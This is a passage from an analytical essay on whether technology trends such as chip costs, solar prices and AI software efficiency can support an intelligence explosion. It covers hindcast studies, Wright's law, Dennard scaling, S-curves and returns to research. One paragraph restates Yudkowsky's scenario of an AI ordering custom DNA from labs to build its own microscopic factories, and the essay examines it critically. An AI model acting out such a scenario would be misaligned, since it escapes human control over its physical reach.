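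The objection therefore makes a sudden explosion inside one machine less likely, but an explosion across a whole industry could still happen. Yudkowsky attributes a similar position to Hanson. In this scenario, AI systems at first do a small part of the world's intellectual work. Their share increases as they get cheaper, and economic growth speeds up gradually until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. That would still be an enormous change, but many people and companies would take part and have some time to react.

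Some of Cegłowski's other examples, such as Einstein failing to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, are about whether great intelligence brings power over others. A superintelligence could exist without having much of that power.

### Experiments and factories

Even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments. The four-year series assumes that all of the work speeds up when the machines do, including building and testing each new chip. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes two years, of which 0.2 years (about ten weeks) go on tests and manufacturing that faster thinking can't shorten. With f = 1, the doublings then take 2, 1.1, 0.65, 0.43 and 0.31 years, approaching 0.2, so infinitely many of them no longer fit into a finite time. Growth settles into an exponential with five doublings a year, or a 32-fold increase each year. If half of the original two years had been waiting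 time, the limit would be one doubling a year.

The effect is stronger if harder problems also need more experiments. With f = 1.41 for both the thinking and the waiting, the doublings take 2, 1.56, 1.3 and 1.2 years, then lengthen again as experiments take up most of the time. To prevent this slowdown, the machines would have to run experiments faster or learn more from each one.

Yudkowsky accepts that sensors and laboratory equipment have improved more slowly than computers. He also no longer expects Moore's law to matter much, because new chip factories take so long to build. He expects an AI to look first for better algorithms and for more of the computers that already exist. This is his strongest reply, because some advances in software can take effect without new factories. It is weaker where the only way to test a new training method is to train a large model with it. An AI that already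 ran on much of the world's available hardware would also struggle to obtain more, although Yudkowsky thinks it would probably have more to gain from better algorithms.

He imagines that an AI will next work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom molecules, some within 72 hours, and use the results to build its own microscopic factories. This would bypass the chip industry, but it depends on a technology that did not exist and on the experiments working after very few attempts. A person can therefore accept that machines will speed up the writing of software without accepting that they will soon avoid the delays of physical experiments and manufacturing.

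## How well past technology trends predicted the future

Moravec, Kurzweil and Solomonoff all projected the fall in the price of computing decades into the future, and Solomonoff admitted that he was partly relying on faith. Researchers have since tested this kind of forecast on the records of dozens of technologies. They use hindcasts, in which they pick a past year, make a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compare it with what happened.

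### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six proposed laws of progress, using yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. Each record covers between 10 and 39 years. The paper measures progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit.

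| Law | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore (generalized) | Time: the cost falls by the same percentage every year |
| Wright | Cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year, because large factories are cheaper per unit |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative production and current production |
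| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

The generalized Moore's law extends Moore's original law about transistor counts to the cost of any technology. For each starting year, the researchers fitted every law to the data up to that year and predicted the cost in each later year. They measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, so predicting twice the true cost counted as much as predicting half of it.

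Wright's law made the best forecasts. The generalized Moore's law was close behind, but did somewhat worse over long periods, and Goddard's law did worst over short ones. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. It explained the same fall in cost in two ways, and it fitted chance variation in the data as if it were part of the trend.

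The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 per cent a year. For example, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Halfway between those dates, the forecast implies about 3.5 cents for home systems, or 2.3 cents for large plants, whose power costs about two thirds as much. Dardour and Zamora (2026) put the world average for new large plants in 2025 at 4.4 cents. That is almost twice the forecast, but inflation since 2009 explains part of the difference, and the error is within the expected range. After more than a decade of steep declines, the cost did not fall from 2024 to 2025, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026).

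Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential improvement in many industries, which contradicts Bill Gates's claim that it is rare. Gates also said that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", and he was right about the speed, since few products outside computing have improved nearly as fast as chips.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, the natural logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a constant drift μ and a random shock n:

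y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so an unexpected 10 per cent rise makes every later forecast 10 per cent higher. If costs followed a fixed trend line instead, they would return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts than the fixed line on average, especially over short periods.

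The table gives some of their estimates. The noise, K, is the typical size of the yearly shocks.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift μ | Noise K | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 10 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 18 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7 years |
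| Danish wind turbines | 20 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | 0.07 | no clear trend |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | rising |

Technologies that improve quickly tend to improve unevenly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) lists this pattern among the known facts about performance. Farmer and Lafond did not expect it. They suggest that faster progress may involve riskier investments or amplify fluctuations.

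For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes in cost, the expected squared error is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the squared error. The other term comes from not knowing the true drift. Estimating the drift as an average over m changes gives a squared error of K²/m. The forecast repeats that error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its square is τ² times as large, which gives K²τ²/m.

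For a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket is 100 if the record contains five yearly changes and about 32 if it contains 33. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so the longer record reduces it by a little over 40 per cent. Even an infinitely long record would leave the bracket at 20. When the forecast horizon τ equals the number of yearly changes m, uncertainty about the drift contributes as much to the squared error as all the future shocks. Measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete go back only to 2019, so τ would exceed m in a forecast for the late 2030s.

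In more than 6,000 hindcasts, the errors grew with distance into the future as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, so the shocks are not independent. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with a parameter θ, which they set at 0.63 to match the hindcasts. They also found that longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they could test well. If trends had often changed direction, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

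### The forecast for solar modules

A solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a noise of 0.15. The calculation for 2030, 17 years ahead, runs as follows:

1. The expected change in the logarithm is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7. Since e^(−1.7) is 0.18, the middle forecast is about $0.15.
2. The formula gives a squared error of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58. The correction for linked shocks multiplies this by 1.84, which gives 1.07, so the typical error is 1.03.
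3. For modules to cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, the forecast would have to be wrong by 1.7, or 1.65 times the typical error. On a normal distribution, the chance of an error at least that large in that direction is about 5 per cent.

Without the correction, the chance would be only about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent range for 2030 is from 2 cents to about $1.20, in 2013 dollars.

The same calculation gives a middle forecast of 22 cents for 2026, with a range from 4 cents to $1.25. pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026) gives an export price of 10.6 cents for a standard Chinese module in November 2026. PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026) reports an average price of 12.8 cents for the cheapest type in Europe that September. American buyers paid much more, with a median of 28.5 cents between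 November 2025 and February 2026 according to TaiyangNews' *Anza* (2026), but that is still only about a third of the 2013 price.

The unlikely outcome now looks far less likely than 5 per cent, because the Chinese price would have to rise almost eightfold by 2030. This is only a modest success for the method, because the price was likely to fall within a range as wide as 4 cents to $1.25, and solar power was already a well-known success when Farmer and Lafond chose it. The hindcasts across 53 technologies are better evidence.

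Prices can also rise for a while without breaking the trend. Chinese module prices climbed by more than 30 per cent in a few weeks, to 11.5 cents in January 2026. According to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026), this was partly because China was removing an export rebate and partly because silver was expensive. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the typical yearly shock is larger than the average yearly fall in price, so module prices should rise in about one year out of four.

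### Coal and nuclear power

The price of coal has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years but shows no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond found that coal, adjusted for inflation, cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890. Solar cells and nuclear power stations both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Between 1956 and 2013, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330, while electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

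More efficient power stations would not have given coal a similar trend. A typical plant turns about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that share would be a major achievement, but it would only halve the fuel needed for each unit of electricity. Solar modules improve by the same factor in about seven and a half years.

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. They judged this from each technology's whole record, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have seen the data from 1990. Their hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue in technologies that turned out to improve, but are less useful for predicting which new technologies will improve.

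For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was also some evidence that progress tended to be slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to test this.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. Under Wright's law, the cost of each unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. If Q is the number of units made so far, the cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where a larger w means a faster fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a fall of 23 per cent.

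Wright's law is hard to tell from the generalized Moore's law because production usually grows exponentially too. Lafond and colleagues used a longer solar record than the earlier study did, and in it the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Wright's law then predicts that the logarithm of the cost will fall by 0.38 × 0.318, or 0.121, a year, which matches the measured fall. Devendra Sahal pointed out this connection in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that it held closely across their 62 technologies.

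Researchers can distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law only by studying technologies whose cumulative production has grown irregularly. These are scarce, because a running total smooths out the variation in annual output. When Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 products, the two laws' forecast errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction. Wright's law did slightly better, but the researchers had used the true production figures for the forecast years, which someone making a real forecast would have to guess.

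The two laws give different forecasts for what happens when production stops growing. Suppose solar factories kept making the same number of modules every year. Under the generalized Moore's law, the cost would keep falling by about 11 per cent a year. Under Wright's law, the decline would slow and no longer be exponential, because each fall of 23 per cent requires cumulative production to double. Doubling took about 2.2 years while production was growing, but the next three doublings would take about 3.1, 6.3 and 12.6 years.

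This matches the history of chips, where growing sales paid for increasingly expensive factories. But Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has shown that production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs may instead raise production. Firms that expect large sales may also spend more on research. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* argues that the amount of effort in a field matters little to its rate of improvement, which depends at least partly on technical features such as how the components interact. This is close to Kevin Kelly's view that the pace is inherent in the materials.

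If Wright is right about the cause, the cost of computing will keep falling exponentially only while the production of chips keeps growing exponentially.

### What the tests leave out

The three studies of cost give little information about what a technology can do. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which became much better as well as cheaper, but the price per set doesn't measure the improvement. Benson and Magee measured performance directly in 28 fields of technology and found that it improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). At those rates, performance would double in about 23 years in the slowest field and in little more than a year in the fastest. Exponential improvement therefore appears in measures of performance as well as price.

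Predicting which new inventions will matter is much harder than predicting the cost of existing ones. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked at 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* had chosen between 2001 and 2005. Of the 33 he considered specific enough to assess, only four had yearly sales above $10 billion, mostly by 2015, and 14 had less than $100 million. The editors had missed smartphones, cloud computing and tablets. However, sales at a single date can understate a technology's importance. Funk put natural language processing, a 2001 choice, between $1 billion and $5 billion, and that field has since produced large language models.

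The tests also give no direct support to Kurzweil's claim that progress speeds up. None of the six laws makes improvement speed up simply with the passage of time, so the hindcasts can't show how well such a forecast would have done. Nagy and colleagues do cite evidence that information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which agrees with Kurzweil's chart of twentieth-century computers. They take this to suggest that a constant rate is a good approximation only over short periods.

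Finally, the records come mostly from published studies of technologies whose costs had fallen. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excluded products that failed sooner. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" in their own collection. Many of its records are for chemicals and come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those records end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the raw material for many of the chemicals, so the hindcasts were not tested on the years that followed.

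## How exponential trends end, and why the end is hard to see coming

Airliners became about six times as fast in just over thirty years, then stopped getting faster. In a 2014 talk published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski uses this history to warn people who expect computers to keep improving.

| Decade | Airliner | Cruising speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Junkers G 24 | 170 |
| 1930s | Douglas DC-3 | 333 |
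| 1940s | Boeing Stratocruiser | 480 |
| 1950s | Boeing 707 | nearly 1,000 |
| 2010s | Boeing 787 | about 900 |

The 707's figure is near the top of its cruising range, so in practice the two jets fly at about the same speed. Speed had doubled about every thirteen years up to the 707. At that rate, an airliner in 2014 would have flown at about 20,000 km/h and reached the far side of the Earth in an hour.

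The writer G. Harry Stine made a bolder extrapolation in a 1961 article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative". He charted vehicle speeds over time, got a curve steeper than an exponential, and concluded that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He added "It may be sooner", according to *STINE*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list. Another message to the list, *PREDICTION*, said in 1996 that Stine's article already contained many of the ideas behind the singularity.

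Boeing's engineers had better evidence than a chart that airliners would keep getting faster, because military aircraft had already flown at three times the speed of sound. Concorde, the European supersonic airliner, later carried passengers across the Atlantic for about 25 years. Boeing put its top engineers on the 2707, an airliner designed to fly at 2,900 km/h, almost three times the speed of sound, and left the 747 to what Cegłowski calls its B team. The 747 was meant to carry passengers until the supersonic planes arrived in the 1970s and then to carry freight, which is why it has a hump that makes it easier to load.

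Cegłowski gives several reasons why supersonic travel did not spread. Faster planes needed exotic materials and enormous amounts of fuel. They also made sonic booms, and after six months of test flights over Oklahoma City, the US Air Force concluded that the constant noise bothered people. Their exhaust damaged the ozone layer. And very few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Higher speeds were physically possible but expensive, so the outcome depended on what passengers would pay and what people on the ground would put up with, neither of which can be read from a chart of past speeds.

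### Dennard scaling and the heat limit

Processor clock speeds levelled off around 2005 because of a limit that engineers had known about for thirty years. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) calls the levelling-off a "stunning break" after decades of improvement.

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. A new generation of chips typically has transistors 0.7 times as wide as before, which halves their area, as the lecture notes *CMOS VLSI Design* explain. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. If capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or 0.34. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times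 as often, and twice as many fit in the same space. The heat from each square millimetre is therefore

0.34 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 1

times what it was before. The chip does 2.8 times as much work without getting any hotter. These rules became a roadmap for the whole industry, according to Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*.

But the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and it leaks a little current even when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold too, and the leakage then rises exponentially. Figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) imply that lowering the threshold by 0.16 volts multiplies the leakage by about 100. This relationship depends on temperature rather than size, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help.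 If the voltage stays where it is, the switching energy falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, and the heat from each square millimetre becomes 0.7 × 1.4 × 2, or about twice what it was. After three generations, each square millimetre would produce about eight times as much heat.

Horowitz and his co-authors found in 2005 that voltages had almost stopped falling. Chips were already hot, because designers had been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed. Heat per unit of area had risen thirtyfold in about twenty years. Clock speeds had doubled with each generation, but faster transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4. Designers got the other factor of 1.4 by dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that it did less on each tick. That method would have reached its limit within about five generations even without the heat, because a clock can't produce clean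 pulses if the steps are too short.

The industry knew about the leakage problem but misjudged its effect. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an unfinished investigation posted online, compares successive editions of the semiconductor roadmap. In the 1999 edition, the industry warned that a "Red Brick Wall" of unsolved problems could stop further shrinking by 2005, and in the 2001 edition it moved the possible date to as early as 2003. Yet the 2005 edition still projected that clock speeds would rise by 17 per cent a year until 2022. The roadmap did not include the limit on power among its reasons for slower clocks until 2007, when the projected growth rate was cut to 8 per cent. Even at that rate, clocks would have risen from the roadmap's 4.7 GHz in 2007 to 20 GHz by 2026, but the fastest desktop processors run at about 6 GHz.

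In 2001 it would have been hard to tell which of the unsolved problems would prove decisive. The roadmap also listed the insulating layer inside each transistor, which had become so thin that current leaked through it. Engineers spent about a decade looking for a better material, and Intel was selling chips made with one by 2007. When the investigator asked Dennard whether the roadmaps had been wishful thinking, he declined to judge but said that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

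Processors kept improving in other ways. Two circuits running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed with less energy, because slower circuits need less voltage. Horowitz and his co-authors also recommended specialized circuits, which avoid much of the overhead of a general-purpose processor. Both methods suit neural networks, since training them consists largely of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time.

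As a result, people disagree about whether the trend has ended. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) discusses whether Moore's law died in 2014, and mentions that some people say it ended in 2010, while Intel still promotes it. A commenter on the post prefers 2005, when the programmer Herb Sutter drew attention to the clock problem. Some of this disagreement is about which curve to call Moore's law.

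### How little warning an S-curve gives

Suppose a quantity A follows an S-curve with ceiling K, and let E be the exponential that it resembled at the start. Then

A = E/(1 + E/K), which rearranges to A = E × (1 − A/K).

The S-curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10 per cent below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50 per cent below. Between those two points the exponential, E, grows ninefold, from K/9 to K, which takes 3.2 doublings.

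A quantity on an S-curve with an initial doubling time of two years takes a little over six years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half. If the initial doubling time is four months, it takes about a year. People who fit S-curves to measurements of AI therefore get less warning of a slowdown when the trend is fast.

Random variation makes the bend harder to see. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors halved every 17 months, with a typical yearly shock of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the amount of computing that a dollar buys grew at the same rate, with the same noise, and then began to level off. Over the roughly 4.5 years that the 3.2 doublings would take, random shocks would typically add up to 0.24 × √4.5, or 0.51, while the levelling-off would lower the curve by 0.59. Even when computing per dollar had reached half its ceiling, a forecaster could easily mistake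 the levelling-off for a run of bad years.

### Modis's case for S-curves

Modis, a physicist by training, thinks every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. One of his examples in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) is the total amount of oil produced in the United States. He shows that an exponential fitted the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. The two curves separated only after the total had reached roughly 20 per cent of the S-curve's ceiling.

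Modis also claims to estimate how much growth is left. He argues that a trend that still looks exponential can't have passed about 13 per cent of its ceiling, because beyond that point its departure from an exponential would be obvious. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) adds that a process below 10 per cent of its ceiling can't yet have a serious impact on society, just as a tree seedling at less than a tenth of its full height can still be eaten by rabbits. By this reasoning, a trend that looks exponential and already matters must lie between 10 and 13 per cent, so its ceiling is only seven to ten times its present level, which Modis considers too little for a singularity.

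The comparison with seedlings does not work for chips. They already had a serious impact on society by 2000, when Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors. One of the largest chips of 2021 had 58.2 billion, almost 1,400 times as many.

Modis's own forecasts had the same problem. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s, but at a doubling every two years they had risen more than twentyfold by 2021. He also expected growth in internet use outside the United States and the European Union to pause at 33 per cent of the population. Peter Leyden later counted 4 billion internet users worldwide. Even if that included every American and European, more than 40 per cent of everyone else must have been online.

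It is very hard to estimate a ceiling from the early part of a curve, as Modis's work on world population shows. When he used data from 1900 onwards, his S-curve flattened out below about 10 billion people. When he applied the same method to data going back two thousand years, the ceiling was 1,750 billion, to be reached around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. Modis suggests that both curves could be right if further S-curves follow the present one, which is very close to what Kurzweil says about computers.

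### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve and that Moore's law is one such curve. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, he argues that the pressure to find a new method grows as the old one nears its limits. Engineers could not make vacuum tubes smaller and still maintain the vacuum, so they turned to transistors. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* reports that computing power has multiplied 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, which is 54 doublings, or one about every 18 months, across several changes of technology. Modis's oil example also fits this pattern, because American output declined for decades after 1970 until fracking raised it above the old peak.

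Modis accepts that one S-curve can follow another, but expects a slow period in between, about as long as the period of fast growth. For chips he predicted a lull of about 20 years, with new growth starting around 2030. He also thinks the series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

Modis and Kurzweil agree about single technologies, so the evidence that could decide between them must come from periods when one technology replaces another. If Modis is right, computing per dollar should stay nearly flat for years at a time, whereas if Kurzweil is right, it should keep growing through the change, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

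So far the record supports neither. Computing per dollar continued to grow after clock speeds stalled, so the long lull did not come, but doubling has slowed. In the discussion under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a former chip designer uses figures from Wikipedia to show that three successive hundredfold improvements took six, nine and eleven years, which means doubling every 11, 16 and 20 months.

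The post defends Kurzweil, arguing that growth has slowed in recent years only because one technology, the graphics chip, is ageing. It says that a 2023 graphics card, which performed about 80 trillion calculations a second per $1,000, still lies on his long-term curve. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* says instead that computing fell two orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's projection of about 10¹⁶ for that year.

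Much of this contradiction comes from Kurzweil's assumption that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Without that assumption, his 2001 projection comes to about 2 × 10¹⁴, two and a half times what the card achieved. So his forecast for ordinary computing was good, but the growth no longer seems to be speeding up. In 2001 he emphasized that the trend curved upwards, but he more recently described it to Science Friday as "a straight line on a logarithmic graph".

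Computing prices in 2030 will be a clearer test of Kurzweil's accelerating curve. According to the 2023 post, computing should be about 1,000 times cheaper by then if the curve holds, but about 10 times cheaper if growth is merely exponential.

Airliners are a problem for Kurzweil because a faster successor was built and flown, yet the trend toward higher speeds still ended. He says that better communications met many of the needs people once travelled for. But airliners stopped getting faster decades before video calls became common, and people fly far more now than they did then. Kevin Kelly has a better explanation in The Technium: most of Kurzweil's curves are for technologies based on information, and those based on energy, including transport, generally don't double in the same way. Engineers can keep shrinking the parts that store or process bits, but an airliner has to stay large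 enough to carry people.

### Cegłowski's prediction for 2060

Cegłowski predicted in 2014 that the internet of 2060 would look "recognizably the same" as it did in 2014. He thought computers had become good enough, as airliners had. He said Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor but wouldn't, because most people didn't need one.

Cegłowski was largely right for the first eight years, because TikTok was the only newcomer that Karpf found among the dominant services. Since then, chatbots have become a common way to look things up and to write text or code, a larger change than Cegłowski expected. But websites, e-mail and online video are still easy to recognize, and the prediction has more than thirty years to run.

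Cegłowski's reasoning has held up less well than his prediction. He told his audience that AI researchers saw slow, linear progress, and that the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons. By then, neural networks that learned from examples were winning image-recognition contests, and within ten years chatbots built on such networks were in common use. He was right that few people needed a faster computer for browsing the web. But AI companies later wanted as much computing power as they could buy, and their orders paid for further improvement, whereas faster air travel never had a comparable customer.

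Moore said that "no physical thing can continue to change exponentially forever", in a remark Modis quotes, and he expected his own law to end around 2015. Bill Joy had once expected chips to stop improving around 2010, and Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. Transistor counts were still doubling in 2021. All three were right that the exponential would end, but estimating when requires knowing what keeps a particular trend going, such as falling voltages or passengers willing to pay for speed, and how much longer that can last.

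## Whether each improvement costs more research than the last

Chip makers kept Moore's law going by employing more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found rising effort and falling returns in other industries, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

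If each improvement in AI also takes more research than the last, self-improving machines might slow down rather than set off an intelligence explosion. For chips, though, the research needed for each doubling rose slowly compared with the gains.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The method is a form of accounting. Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the product of two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

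Suppose that 1,000 researchers kept transistor counts growing at 41 per cent a year in 1971, doubling them every two years, and that 18,000 researchers keep them growing at the same rate now. Research productivity, or growth per researcher, would then have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

The same calculation can be applied to a whole economy. The number of American researchers has multiplied, but productivity growth has fluctuated only slightly, according to Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020). Research productivity has also fallen in medicine and agriculture. Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth came from large increases in research effort that offset this decline.

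"Harder to find" refers here to percentage growth. After 21 doublings, a chip has about two million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds two million times as many as the first did. If 18 times as many researchers achieve it, each adds over 100,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did at the start. But percentages are the right measure for an intelligence explosion, because it depends on how long each doubling takes.

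The calculation also counts all chip research as work on density. Researchers worked on speed and power use too, so part of the apparent decline may come from including that effort.

### What the chip figures mean for machine researchers

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times performance doubles when total research effort doubles. An estimate for chips needs the number of doublings over which the effort rose 18-fold. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* dates the comparison from 1971, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times between then and 2014. If each doubling took f times as much research as the one before, then

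f = 18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15 and r = ln 2/ln 1.15 ≈ 5.

If we count 24 doublings, up to about 2020, r is close to 6. Either way, r is far above 1, the threshold at which machines doing the research would speed up their own progress. In Yudkowsky's example of programs that design the chips they run on, an f of 1.15 would lengthen the infinite series of doublings from 4 years to only about 4.7.

The 18-fold increase supports both sides. Each doubling took more research than the last, but only about 15 per cent more, and AI researchers running on the chips would have become twice as fast each time.

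A standard equation for research shows how both can be true. Let A be the level of a technology and R the research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A positive β means further progress gets harder as the technology improves. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. In this equation r is λ/β, so if λ is 1, an r of 5 means β is 0.2. With these values, when A doubles and the number of human researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 13 per cent. If the researchers' speed also doubles, the growth rate rises by 74 per cent, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

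People designed the chips, so this doesn't mean that chips came close to an explosion. Recent work on the intelligence explosion focuses on software, which machines could improve without waiting for new chips.

### Estimates for AI software

When a technology and the research effort behind it both grow at steady rates, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's growth rate. For AI software, the technology is usually measured by its efficiency, meaning how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing power.

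In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is their ratio, 1.07. Doubling the total research effort would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

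He also collects earlier estimates. Some come from Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit research organization, and his colleagues Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden. Davidson had previously revised Cotra's forecast. Three others come from Epoch, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Middle value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds | none given | 1 to 4 |
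| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the middle values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. The estimates are also not independent, because Tadepalli takes most of his efficiency figures from the same literature.

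The efficiency figures are the weakest part of the data. Tadepalli prefers to measure efficiency by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. It fell 3.2-fold a year, which would make r about 1.4. But this figure comes from the prices of a few openly available models over a short period, so he averaged it with three estimates based on training.

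It is also unclear what to count as research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes computing power as well as staff, weighting each by its share of spending. It cites estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. The table applies those figures to the paper's range of efficiency estimates. The results are rough because the figures cover different companies and years.

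| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The first two rows come from the same research, which found faster progress in large models than in small ones. Some improvements in method therefore seem to pay off only when companies also train larger models. If computing power stopped growing, efficiency might improve more slowly than in the past, and the true r for software alone would be lower than these figures.

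Tadepalli adds that efficiency can't produce an explosion if machines can't do enough of the work. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and the tasks that only people can do limit total output. If machines do half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half. But if every task is indispensable, total output can at most double, however fast the machines are. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, to the degree Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about six times the original output.

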